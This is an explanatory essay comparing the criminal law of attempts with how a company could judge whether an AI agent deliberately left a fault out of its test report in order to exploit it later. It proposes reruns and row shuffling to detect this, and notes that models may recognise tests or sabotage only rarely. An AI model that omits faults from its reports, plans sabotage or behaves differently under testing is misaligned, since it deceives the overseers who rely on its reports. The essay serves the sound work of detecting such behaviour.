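Courts face a similar problem when the police stop somebody before the intended harm happens. They have to decide whether the person attempted a crime or only prepared for one, since preparation alone is usually not punishable as an attempt. Jacobs (2011), in *Crossing the Line into Crime*, describes a dispute about why the law punishes attempts. Objectivists look for harm, such as danger to a victim or fear in the community. Subjectivists hold people responsible for what they intended, and treat their acts as evidence of that intention.

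Taken to extremes, these views lead to a last-act test and a first-act test. Under a last-act test, a person has attempted a crime only after doing everything necessary on their part. Jacobs gives the example of a jeweller who faked a burglary to defraud his insurers but had not attempted the fraud, because he had not yet told them about the burglary. Under a first-act test, any step taken with criminal intent is enough. This would convict people who might have changed their minds, and it would encourage the police to rely on confessions. For the billing company, the last-act test would mean waiting until fault 6 was in the live code, while the first-act test could condemn an agent for building the matrix.

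The New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed a test between these extremes in a 1902 textbook and applied it in the Court of Appeal in *R v Barker* in 1924. The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, and a detective and a policeman had confronted Barker there. Barker later admitted that he had intended to commit an offence, but his lawyer argued that intention alone was not a crime.

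Salmond's judgment, which *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* quotes, held that an act is a criminal attempt only if the act itself shows its criminal purpose. Other evidence of purpose could not turn an act "of innocent or ambiguous significance" into an attempt. By this standard, building the matrix would not be attempted sabotage, even if the agent had written that it wanted a fault to exploit. Leaving fault 6 out of the report would not be attempted sabotage either, because agents also leave out rows by accident.

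In a standard objection to Salmond's test, a man stops beside a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. He may want to smoke or to burn the haystack, and the act looks the same either way. Even if he then confesses that he meant to start a fire, under the test his confession can't be used to settle what the match was for.

A real case from Hertfordshire shows that the objects a person carries may prove little about their purpose. Herts Past Policing describes a man who gave himself up for setting fire to a stack and was carrying matches and a pipe. He later said that smoking had caused the fire and that he had told the constable so, which the constable denied. The stack had burned down, so this was not a case of attempt, but the matches and pipe were just as ambiguous.

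The test led New Zealand's courts to some strange results. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* describes a 1936 case in which an elderly man had invited a child into his hut. The court had conclusive evidence of his criminal intention, but held that the invitation was too remote from the offence because it could have been innocent. In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), the court applied the same rule to a man who had climbed into somebody else's car. He admitted that he meant to steal the battery, but was not guilty of attempting to steal it because people get into cars for other reasons.

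By then the test had also become muddled. In 1928 the Court of Appeal had added a requirement that the accused have "started out" to commit the offence, without explaining how to tell whether they had. Judges therefore had to apply both Salmond's test and a separate, vaguer test of how close the act was to the crime.

New Zealand abandoned Salmond's test in the Crimes Act 1961. Under section 72(3), which Jacobs reproduces, an act that is "immediately or proximately connected" with the crime can be an attempt even if nothing the person did made the intention unmistakable. Some American states may still use a version of the old test, according to Lumen Learning's *8.1 Attempt*.

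The Supreme Court of New Zealand considered the role of intention again in *Justin Ames Johnston v The Queen* (2016). A girl's father had found Johnston at night near the outbuilding where she slept. The prosecution relied on his earlier visits, previous sexual assaults and statements about his intentions, while he argued that he might have been there to commit a burglary. The court held that judges could use evidence of his intentions when deciding whether he had gone beyond preparation, and it upheld his conviction for attempted sexual violation. According to vLex's *Justin Ames Johnston v R*, the court reasoned that ignoring intention would revive the rule that Parliament had abolished.

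The court also wrote, in a passage that Oxford University Press (2018) quotes, that clear intent does not turn mere preparation into an attempt. But knowing the plan makes it easier to tell how far a person has carried it out.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute the institute adopted in 1962, instead requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, this wording was meant to extend liability to people who were not yet close to completing the crime. To reduce the risk of convicting the innocent, the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The Hawaii State Legislature enacted nearly the same rule in *Part I. Criminal Attempt*.

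Corroboration is a better model for the company than Salmond's test because it lets the company combine what the agent wrote with what it did. Suppose the agent had written that fault 6 might be useful later. On its own, this could be an innocent remark about a future test. If the agent then left fault 6, and no other fault, out of its report, the omission would support the more worrying reading. The omission would be much weaker evidence without the remark, since one honest agent in five leaves something out.

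### Running the agent again

The company can repeatedly restart the agent from just after it finished the matrix, change one circumstance, and count how often it leaves out fault 6. A court has no similar way to test whether the smoker would still have lit his match if the haystack had not been there.

The company might let the agent expect a later job on the currency code in 200 runs, and tell it in another 200 that a different team will do that job. Suppose the agent leaves out fault 6 in 30 of the runs where it expects access and in 6 of the others. Carelessness alone would not explain why the agent left the fault out more often when it expected a chance to use it. The company should also try an irrelevant change, such as telling the agent that a different team will handle the invoice layout, in case any mention of another team makes the agent more careful.

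The company can also shuffle the rows of the matrix. If the agent keeps dropping whichever row is in a particular position, it probably has trouble with long lists. If it keeps dropping the currency fault wherever it appears, the company has to explain what is special about currency, although the cause might still be innocent, such as a confusing description.

Reruns measure only what a model tends to do, whereas a criminal court has to decide what a defendant did and intended on one occasion. But a company deciding whether to use the model again needs to know what it tends to do.

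Reruns can also fail. The model may recognise that it is being tested, or the provider may have withdrawn it, as happened with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A model that sabotages one job in 100,000 would probably behave honestly in all 400 runs. Restarting from the middle of the original trace helps somewhat, because it preserves the circumstances that may have prompted the behaviour.

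The consequences also differ from those in criminal law. Jacobs explains that the law is reluctant to punish preparation partly because people may still change their minds, and partly because a conviction marks them as criminals. A company that takes a model off a billing job is not convicting anyone, so it can act on weaker evidence than a court would need. But withdrawing the model everywhere would stop all the honest work its copies do, so it should require much stronger evidence.

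If the reruns show no difference, the company could keep using the model to shorten test suites, without letting it edit the live billing code. If the omissions depend on later access to the currency code, the company should stop giving the model jobs with that access, even though it may never learn what the original agent meant to do with fault 6.
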